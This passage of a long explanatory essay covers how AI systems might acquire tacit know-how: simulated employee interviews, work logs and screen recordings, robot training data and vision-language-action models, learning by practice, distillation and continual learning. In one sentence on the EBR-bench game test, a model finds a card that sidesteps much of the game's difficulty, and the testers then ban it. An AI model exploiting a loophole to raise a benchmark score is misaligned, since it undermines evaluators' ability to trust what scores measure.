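Zuin and colleagues tested it on invented companies whose employees were also played by GPT-4o mini. One employee began with a full description of the table, and facts about each column spread to others in the way that an infection does. The rate at which people passed on a fact fell with time *t*:

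*β*(*t*) = *β*₀*e*^(−*γt*)

Here *β*₀ is the initial rate and *γ* sets how quickly it declines. By the time the interviews began, some employees knew about several columns and many knew about none. The researchers ran 864 simulations, varying the size and structure of the companies.

| Employees in the company | Average number of contacts | Interviews that reached the person who knew everything | Final score the model gave itself |
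|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7 | 48% | 7.57 |
| 75 | 26.7 | 28% | 7.59 |
| 200 | 36.1 | 14% | 7.13 |

The interviewer could usually manage without finding the one person who knew everything. In companies with 200 employees, it reached that person only 14% of the time, but its descriptions scored almost as well as those from small companies.

The headline result, that the interviewer recovered the full knowledge in 94.9% of simulations, means much less than it seems to, because a description only had to mention every column to count and the interviewer knew the column names from the start. Other results were more modest. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The interviewer's average score for its own work fell from 7.43 to 6.75 when it could see the original description.

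The simulation also leaves out what makes tacit knowledge hard to capture. A language model wrote every fact in advance, so every fact could be put into words. The simulated employees had no reason to protect their jobs and, unlike surgeons, no habits so automatic that they had stopped noticing them. Kunumi, the Brazilian company where the researchers work, now uses the method with real employees. The researchers say early results show better documentation, but they give no figures.

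### Logs, recordings and paid examples

Companies can also learn from what employees do instead of what they say. Most business software logs who did what and when. Process mining software groups these entries by case, such as one invoice, puts them in order and maps the paths that cases actually took.

Suppose that, according to a company's manual, a clerk checks each invoice, a manager approves it and the bank pays it. In the log, invoices from one supplier nearly always go back to the warehouse before anyone approves them. This step isn't in the manual, and the reason for it isn't in either document, but the clerk knows that the supplier often charges for full pallets and delivers half-empty ones.

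The explanation may be in the company's messages, if the clerk ever typed it. Shaw mentions a tool called Unblocked, which is meant to reconstruct the background to a software project from notes and conversations. It needs access to all the internal discussions, and it can't recover a decision that two people made over lunch and never wrote down.

Screen recording captures more of the work than a log does. Software on an employee's computer saves images of the screen together with clicks and keystrokes, and developers can train a model on these recordings to predict the employee's next action from what is on the screen. The recordings include the order in which the employee opens files, the figures they check twice and the draft they delete, but not why they checked those figures or the phone call that made them delete the draft.

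Both methods copy bad habits along with good ones. The laboratory study *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* points out that routines make organisations fast and reliable, but that people also apply them automatically in situations where they don't fit. A log of 1,000 invoices would preserve a check that stopped being useful years ago. A company can only hope to tell which habits are worth keeping if it links its records to results, as the customer support system did.

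AI developers can avoid needing companies' private records by paying professionals to produce examples, as OpenAI did for office work. An accountant might build a spreadsheet from a set of accounts, explain each step and list criteria for marking other people's attempts. The developer can then train a model to imitate the example, or reward it for meeting the criteria. Such examples convey professional knowledge well but are less likely to convey knowledge specific to one company, because an accountant working from home on an invented case has no colleagues to ask and no past dealings with difficult suppliers to draw on.

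### Whose knowledge is it?

Recording work raises a question of consent that interviews and paid examples partly avoid, because people who are interviewed or paid at least know what they are handing over. Employees have good reasons to object. The recordings may include private messages, managers could use them to discipline people for slow work, and they could help train a system that does the job without those employees. In customer support, the strongest workers' conversations were the most valuable to learn from, but those workers gained least from the assistant.

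An employer can answer that the computers and the work belong to the company, that software can be set to ignore private accounts, and that new employees benefit from what the company learns. These are reasonable answers on privacy if the company keeps its promises, but they don't deal with the worry about being replaced. Payment or a guarantee about jobs would address that more directly.

The dispute also affects the quality of the recordings because, in line with Hayek's point about active cooperation, employees can decide how much of their know-how to show. Someone who fears being replaced may follow the manual while the software is running and use their shortcuts only when it is off. The company would then have thousands of hours of recordings that contain little more than the manual.

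## Where can robots get bodily skill that text does not carry?

A screen recording of office work consists of the same clicks and keystrokes a model would use to do the job, but a film of somebody folding a shirt does not contain the motor commands a robot needs. Anyone who wants robots to learn from people has to record such commands, estimate them from other recordings, or let the robots find them by trial and error.

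### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Most people would expect the opposite, because they find walking across a room much easier than playing a board game well. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and it still describes their work. "What comes naturally to humans is difficult for robots," says Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind in Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*.

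Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. On this account, moving feels effortless and reasoning feels hard because evolution has refined the brain's control of movement far more than its ability to reason. This would also explain why so much bodily skill is tacit, since the brain systems behind it are far older than language.

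Evolution can't have stored a separate program for every skill, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. It must have supplied mainly a well-designed body and a brain that learns movement quickly. The history of AI also suggests a simpler reason that machines handle language better than movement: developers had trillions of words to train on and very few recordings of movement. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that no internet-scale dataset exists for skilled handwork. Robots should improve quickly with more recordings if the shortage of data is the main obstacle, but recordings may not be enough if the body and brain that evolution supplied matter more.

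### What a description leaves out

Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a policy. At each moment *t* it produces an action:

*a*(*t*) = *π*(*o*(*t*), *ℓ*)

Here *o*(*t*) is what the cameras and other sensors report, *ℓ* is the instruction, and *π* is the policy. The words "Unscrew the cap" supply only *ℓ*. One robot used by NVIDIA researchers has two arms with seven joints each and two hands that can each move in 22 independent ways, which makes 58 independent movements in all. If the policy updates each of them 30 times a second, it has to produce 1,740 numbers a second.

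Playing back a list of numbers that worked yesterday would usually fail, because the bottle is never in quite the same place. The policy has to keep correcting itself. Suppose a glass starts to slip from a robot's fingers. Ignoring friction, it falls a distance *d* in time *t*:

*d* = ½*gt*²

If a glass starts to slip from a robot's hand, a control policy that issues 50 commands a second can tighten the grip after 0.02 seconds, when the glass has fallen 2 millimetres. A policy that responds once a second would be too late, because the glass could fall almost 5 metres in that time. People feel the slip in their fingertips, but a robot's cameras often can't detect it because the fingers hide the place where they touch the glass.

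An instruction doesn't indicate how hard a movement will be. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. To screw one in, the robot has to line up the thread before turning the bulb.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving out finger movement by training one version of their policy only on the paths of people's wrists. It did poorly on every task. The robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

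### Where the recordings come from

In remote operation, a person steers a robot through a task while it records video and the angle of every joint. The joint angles are in exactly the form the robot's control policy has to produce. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that people quickly learn to operate today's robots this way, so the machines can physically do much more than their own policies manage. But the work is slow. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares it to puppetry, with somebody folding the same towel over and over. Many systems also don't let the operator feel what the robot touches, so they record how people work without a sense of touch.

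A cheaper method is to film people with a head-mounted camera and use software to estimate where their hands are in each frame. Hoque and colleagues recorded 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces, with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint. Ordinary online video is far more plentiful, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering precise three-dimensional movement from it is very difficult. Cameras also don't record force, so these videos, like films of bakers, don't capture how hard the hands press.

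A robot can practise thousands of times in simulation without breaking anything. This works well for flying, walking and backflips. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because it depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that are never perfectly smooth. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots can also learn from their own trials, because a working robot records its contact with real objects, including its failures. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. A robot can only collect data this way on jobs it can already attempt, and most industrial robots repeat a single movement such as a weld.

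| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Exact robot movements and video | Often the operator's sense of touch; variety, because it is slow |
| Video from a worker's viewpoint | Human hand movements in many real places | Force, and the commands for a robot's different body |
| Simulation | Unlimited practice with every quantity known | Accurate friction, contact and deformation |
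| The robot's own trials | Real results, including failures | Tasks the robot can't yet attempt |

### How a pretrained model becomes a controller

Most developers now combine these recordings with a model that has already learned from text and images. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The one that Zheng and colleagues built works as follows:

1. The developers start with a pretrained model that takes in pictures and text, so it can already find "the red lid" in a photograph.
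2. They attach a second network, the action expert, which produces movements instead of words.
3. At each step, the pretrained part turns the camera images and the instruction into a long list of numbers. The action expert receives this list along with the current state of the robot's joints.
4. The action expert produces a short sequence of movements.
5. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

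The action expert can't simply learn the average of what people did. If half the people in the recordings reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock it over. Developers avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, they mix a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *ε*:

*x* = (1 − *s*)*ε* + *sa*

The number *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The action expert is given the mixture and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the expert starts from fresh noise and changes it in small steps, each in the direction it predicts. The result is usually close to one of the movements people demonstrated, to the left or to the right.

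Training has three stages. The model first learns to predict hand movements in thousands of hours of video of people. The videos lack the joint-position readings a robot has, so Zheng and colleagues use a placeholder. The second stage matches human movements to the robot's, using about 50 hours of people and only four hours of the robot doing similar tabletop tasks. Finally, the model trains on demonstrations of the particular job, usually 100.

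The first two stages greatly reduce how much data the third needs. After both, the robot folded shirts 88% of the time and unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time, with a single robot demonstration for each kind of object plus 100 human ones. Models that skipped either stage failed. Video of people can therefore replace most of the robot data, but the few hours of data that connect a human hand to a mechanical one still seem necessary.

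Google DeepMind uses a planner to track the whole task and choose each step, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry out that step. This division resembles Stanley and Krakauer's account of motor skill, with the planner choosing the action and the VLA supplying the acuity. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a smaller VLA in the same family can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

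### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. This seems about right. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains about 8 trillion words, and someone who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would need:

8 × 10¹² words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 61,000 years

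The images would take more time. By comparison, the largest dataset from remotely operated robots that Goldberg knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data, which many robots working in parallel had collected in slightly less than a year. At one year of data per year, robotics would take 100,000 years to catch up.

The calculation shows how little data there was, but it is a poor forecast because the rate of collection won't stay the same. If the rate doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data after 17 years, or after six if the rate rose tenfold every year. Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be 100,000 years either, and accepts that training on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots.

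A robot also may not need as much data as a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for less than two years in total, and can already pour water and put on socks. Evolution gave the child a head start, but a VLA also gets one from what its pretrained part has learned about objects and instructions.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric planning of the arm's path. The robots would collect data while earning money, and developers could extend them to similar tasks. Ambi works this way, so Goldberg has a commercial interest in the argument. The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's caution with the optimism of Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who believe humanoid robots could perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years.

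### Does skill grow with hours of video?

*EgoScale* is the best test so far of whether more recordings of people make robots more skilful. Zheng and colleagues gathered 20,854 hours of first-person video, more than 20 times as much as earlier studies had used. The video comes from nearly 10,000 places, including homes, flower shops, repair shops and bakeries, and some of it must show craft knowledge that nobody has written down.

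In one experiment, researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data, gave each the same robot demonstrations, and tested it on five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose steadily from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

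The models' error in predicting hand movements in new videos fell just as steadily:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but this must be a mistake. The error *L* can't be negative because it is an average of squares, but with *D* in hours the formula gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, giving errors of 0.024 for the smallest set and 0.015 for the largest. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then.

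They found "no evidence of diminishing returns", but that is true only for each doubling of the video, not for each extra hour. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although it takes ten times as many extra hours. Each doubling added about 0.095 to the completion score on average. If that continued, the robot would get full marks on these five tasks after about 170,000 hours, or 19 years of video. This is far less than 100,000 years, but the five tasks cover only a small part of what people do with their hands, and they tested each model only about 20 times on most of the tasks.

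The policy receives images, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints. It has no sense of touch, and more video would not add one. Its progress shows that people's visible movements contain a great deal of usable skill, even for handling syringes and playing cards, where one would expect touch to matter a lot.

### Robot models at work

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. The model's most widely reported result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and packed them in the order needed on the line, with a 96% success rate.

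Google DeepMind has not said how many attempts the 96% success rate covers or how fast the robot worked, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If the rate is for a single part and errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). That may be good enough where a person checks the trays, but not where a missing bracket stops the production line.

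Laboratory results for the same model appear in another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
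| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are some of the biggest improvements. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% of their earlier level, depending on the type of task. The zero scores also depend on the exact set-up, since Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July.

Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, helped train the robot by building simulated copies of real scenes from images, then generating thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also analysed videos of failed attempts and suggested what had gone wrong. If general models can do this well, developers will need fewer human demonstrations for each new skill.

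### A language model at the controls

In September 2026 a member of OpenAI's robotics staff connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the fifth version was astonishingly good. Other people soon tried the model on more ordinary tasks. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

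Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

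Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every scene that involved playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and in 31 of the other 70 scenes. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. This fits Moravec's paradox, since a one-year-old can pick up a sock but can't do sums on an abacus. Walking is an exception, because it is one of the oldest skills and every model walked the robot to its goal in every scene.

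Simulations are least reliable for this kind of handwork, but general models have improved on real robots too. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in these tests to tie a knot in a rope.

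Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across several benchmarks. Language models now hold first and second place, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground counts a task as reliably done if the best system succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks reliably done rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

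These results show that a model can get a surprising amount of control without a large set of robot recordings. In the tests with the block and the puzzle piece, though, GPT-6 Astra only decided where the robot's hand should go, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. When it had to send a four-legged robot 50 commands a second directly, it was too slow, and the robot kept going for only five seconds. A model can partly avoid this limit by writing code that runs faster than the model does. The training data may also have included recordings of robots, since OpenAI employs roboticists.

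Language models can control robots much better when they can see the scene. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot. When the model worked from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking out the right object, compared with 30% for conventional software. When it chose among ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. Using camera images is still expensive, at about $5 per attempt.

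Current models are weak at vision even when they don't have to move anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The best models got very few questions wrong on a single try, but a robot has to interpret hundreds of images to load one dishwasher, and misjudging a single edge can break a plate.

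### LeCun's case for abstract prediction

Yann LeCun, who compared a child's visual input with a text corpus, thinks models need to learn from video in a different way. He makes this argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika.

A language model can predict text because it chooses from a limited list of tokens and can give each one a probability. Video frames have too many possible versions to list. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail in video is also unpredictable. When somebody pushes a cup toward the edge of a table, people can predict that the cup will fall but not how the leaves outside the window will move.

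LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *f*, turns each picture *x* into a shorter description that can leave out the leaves. Another, the predictor *g*, predicts the next description instead of the next picture. In a version that also takes account of the robot's action *a*, training would reduce the error:

‖*g*(*f*(*x*(*t*)), *a*(*t*)) − *f*(*x*(*t*+1))‖²

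An encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every picture the same description, but the predictions would then be useless. Preventing this is the main technical difficulty.

LeCun calls a model that predicts the results of actions a world model. A robot could use one to plan in a situation it has never met, for example by searching for a series of actions that the model predicts will put a plate in a rack. LeCun thinks a pure language model can't plan this way and needs training on every kind of situation, which is hopeless because there is no end to them.

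Existing methods now let language models control robots in rooms they have never seen, after five practice attempts, which is hard to square with the claim that they need training for every situation. LeCun could fairly answer that these systems are no longer pure language models, since they learn from images and can write and test code, but then his criticism is less relevant to the models people use. Image and video generators also produce plausible results without listing every possible picture, so the difficulty of making such a list isn't decisive either.

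*EgoScale* partly supports both sides. Its model improves steadily with more video, using ordinary training methods. But it predicts only wrist and finger movements, not pictures, so it ignores the leaves outside the window, as LeCun recommends. The researchers decided in advance which details mattered, whereas LeCun wants the system to find out for itself. Deciding in advance works for sorting cards, where finger movements are most of the skill, but it would work less well for a baker, whose next movement depends on how the dough is changing.

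The failures with dishes and laundry are the best current evidence for LeCun's view, since both require a robot to anticipate how objects will behave when it touches them. They may not remain good evidence for long. In XDOF's records, models failed all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November.

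## Can AI systems learn the rest by practice?

A robot that learns to fold T-shirts by trial and error may fold them in a way no person does. It would have acquired know-how for the same task without copying anyone's. The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn about a baker's method from text, but practice isn't bound by that limit because it supplies new information. Every loaf a machine bakes provides evidence about flour, water and heat, even if no baker has put the same lesson into words.

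Equivalent know-how is enough when only the result matters, but not when the knowledge is about particular people. A machine might learn to make good bread without contact with a baker, but it has to deal with the people involved, or their records, to learn which manager approves refunds or how much room cyclists in one city expect.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own experience. They think imitating people can make a system competent but probably not superhuman. They also think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

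One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

To learn this way, a system has to make many attempts, get a usable score for them, and change in a lasting way as a result. Silver and Sutton focus on the score. In much of current training, they argue, an expert judges an answer without seeing the result of acting on it, so the system can't discover a method that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who ate the cake, rather than from a pastry chef who only read the recipe.

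A grounded score can still be the wrong one. A system that learned to prepare bitter manioc with taste as its score would stop once the bitterness was gone and leave some of the cyanide in, like the mother in Henrich's example. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, but this would help only if somebody noticed the slow poisoning and connected it with the food.

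AlphaProof is also an unusually favourable example, because each attempt took few resources and the checker was reliable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered games such as Go and StarCraft but did not extend to open-ended problems. They also think the time that physical trials take could be a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

### What a thousand attempts cost

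Suppose a system starts out succeeding at a task only once in 1,000 attempts. On average, it needs 1,000 attempts to get its first success, and it has about a 5% chance of needing more than 3,000. If each attempt is a one-minute software test, 1,000 attempts take about 17 hours on one computer, or one minute on 1,000 computers. If each attempt is a cell culture that occupies a laboratory bench for two weeks, 1,000 attempts take about 38 years on one bench. A hundred benches would cut this to 20 weeks, but the benches, cells and staff would cost money.

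Few learners have to start from such a low success rate. The table shows how each of three kinds of help would change the calculation on its own.

| Help available | Average attempts for one success | Bench time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 38 years |
| A simulator rejects 95% of the methods that would fail | 51 | 2 years |
| Knowledge from text raises the success rate to 1 in 20 | 20 | 40 weeks |
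| The system can see which of three steps went wrong | 30 | 60 weeks |

The simulator leaves about 50 of the 999 bad methods, plus the good one. This assumes that it never rejects a good method, which would be hard to achieve in a simulation of living cells.

Prior knowledge is the kind of help that matters most in this example, and the kind language models have most of. People benefit from it too. More than half the beginners in the Active Site trial grew cells within eight weeks, so an estimate of one in 1,000 is far too pessimistic for anyone who can read a protocol and watch a video.

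The last row shows the effect of partial credit. A success rate of one in 1,000 could come from three steps that each go right one time in ten. If a failed attempt shows only that the culture died, the system has to get all three steps right at once. If it can check each step separately and repeat what worked, it needs about ten attempts per step.

Partial credit matters because a bare success or failure contains so little information. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts it at roughly one bit per attempt, which would mean one bit a month for a system practising month-long projects. In fact one bit is the maximum, and applies only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate *p*, the average is:

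*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, learning only whether an attempt succeeded gives an average of 0.011 bits of information, so 1,000 attempts give about 11 bits. A scientist who looks at a failed culture under a microscope gets far more than that from a single attempt.

### Where a computer can check the answer

AI systems can quickly make many attempts at problems in mathematics and software, and a computer can often check the results. In 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have many tricks and hunches that they have never written down, but this gap in the written record did not limit the systems. They may have inferred some of this know-how from published work or found substitutes by practice.

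ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) looks for similar progress on a wider range of work. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects and professional work in finance and law. AI agents had at least 12 hours for each task. They could test their work freely and submit it to a separate judge for a score. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores of five models followed a smooth curve:

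*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score reached by time *t*, *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time to reach half the ceiling, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. If *t*mid is 3 hours and *β* is 1, a model reaches 80% of its ceiling in 12 hours and 96% in 72.

The curve alone doesn't show that the agents learned, because the best score so far can never fall and would tend to rise even if an agent guessed at random. Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, which is stronger evidence of learning. *EdgeBench* also reports that the speed of learning has doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025.

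Even with a reliable score, practice may produce nothing new. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed ideas for training other models, and a computer ran each idea to test it. Reinforcement learning on these results improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas. An evolutionary search guided by the same kind of results did better, finding within ten rounds a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method.

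### One job at a time?

In *Training AI will take longer than you think*, Hugh-Jones (2025) accepts that neural networks can probably do anything people can, but expects AI to master fields one by one in a "slow grind". Pretraining improved many abilities at once because the internet has text about nearly everything. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with right and wrong answers, and Hugh-Jones thinks each job needs its own set of tasks. A good lawyer's tacit skills may be of little use to a doctor, and town planners in Leeds and Bristol may need different skills.

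He grants that models can learn some tacit knowledge from text, such as the culture of an internet forum. He also says that little is known about how tacit knowledge transfers between contexts. His forecast therefore depends heavily on an analogy with people, who take years to specialise.

Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by looking at what AI developers spend money on. Developers pay experts for examples in many fields, and buy practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't have to practice in advance on every program they might use.

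Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agrees but thinks this misses the point, because laboratories prepare their slides differently and it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory. A human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections.

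The biologist's slides are a better argument than the spending. If a million copies of a model could each learn a program on the job in 40 hours, teaching the program once before release would save 40 million hours of practice. Developers would therefore pay for that training even if their models were excellent learners. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he replies that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which no developer can teach in advance.

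Some recent results suggest that skills transfer between jobs better than Hugh-Jones expected. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, could control a simulated humanoid robot after a few practice attempts. The research group Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models earned 65% of the marks, although AI had failed every task in a smaller test by a colleague. The models may have lost some of the other 35% because they lacked the company-specific skill that Patel has in mind, but ordinary mistakes would lower the score in the same way.

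### Giving one copy's skill to the rest

An apprentice who has mastered a craft can't hand the skill to the next apprentice. A model's skill is stored in its weights or in notes it has written, and a developer can copy both exactly. Even 38 bench-years of practice might be worth paying for if every copy of the model could then do the task.

Many copies of a model can also practise at the same time. According to a reply to Patel's essay, a model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data. This wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, since nobody can practise in 1,000 different wars. Patel expects diminishing returns even in ordinary work. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth is unlikely to encounter much that the others missed.

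Combining what different copies of a model have learned is harder than duplicating one of them. *Second Thoughts* doubts that a developer could merge a copy that has worked as an accountant with one that has worked as a therapist, because practice will have changed their weights in different directions. The accounting copy's weights may also contain clients' secrets.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another, avoids merging the weights. In the version described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model grades every token. The grade can be as simple as:

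log(*p*T / *p*S)

Here *p*T and *p*S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to the token. The grade is positive if the teacher gave the higher probability. The student learns much faster because it gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a student reached 70% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of GPU time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. But the teacher must already have the skill, so one system still has to learn it by practice before this kind of distillation can pass it on to others.

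### Do models learn on the job yet?

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use. A model whose weights stay fixed after release can still learn from its context (the text it can consult while working) or by writing notes for later. Second Thoughts tentatively suggests that examples in the context mostly bring out what a model learned in training, and notes that very long contexts are expensive.

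Updating the weights would be more like human learning, but training on a new task can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, who co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Some companies already retrain models on experience from real work. Applied Compute's *Productionizing self-distillation methods* describes training on retries, corrections and users' comments, though the company is describing its own product.

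Progress with notes is easier to measure. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three leading models did not improve at the obscure game Earthborne Rangers in up to 30 attempts. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible card decks. A written strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

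That finding was out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now compares models' scores after ten games with their scores when they have only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median person in Epoch AI's tests. It worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had, and Epoch AI then banned the card. But runs of 18 games added little, and an outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

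Other tests find room for improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks, and hides a pattern in each that a model can't know from pretraining. For example, a game opponent may have a consistent strategy that the model can discover only by playing. Models often read too much into what they had just seen. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested eleven leading models on long sequences of office tasks with their weights frozen, and concluded that continual learning remains a key challenge.

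Patel predicted in December 2025 that developers would make visible progress on continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. The year's results fit the first prediction, and it is too early to judge the second.

### Research judgement as a test case

Good researchers need to know which idea to try, when to give it up and how much evidence is enough. People mostly learn this by working with other researchers, so research is a natural place to look for the effects of missing tacit knowledge. Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI agents have this judgment.

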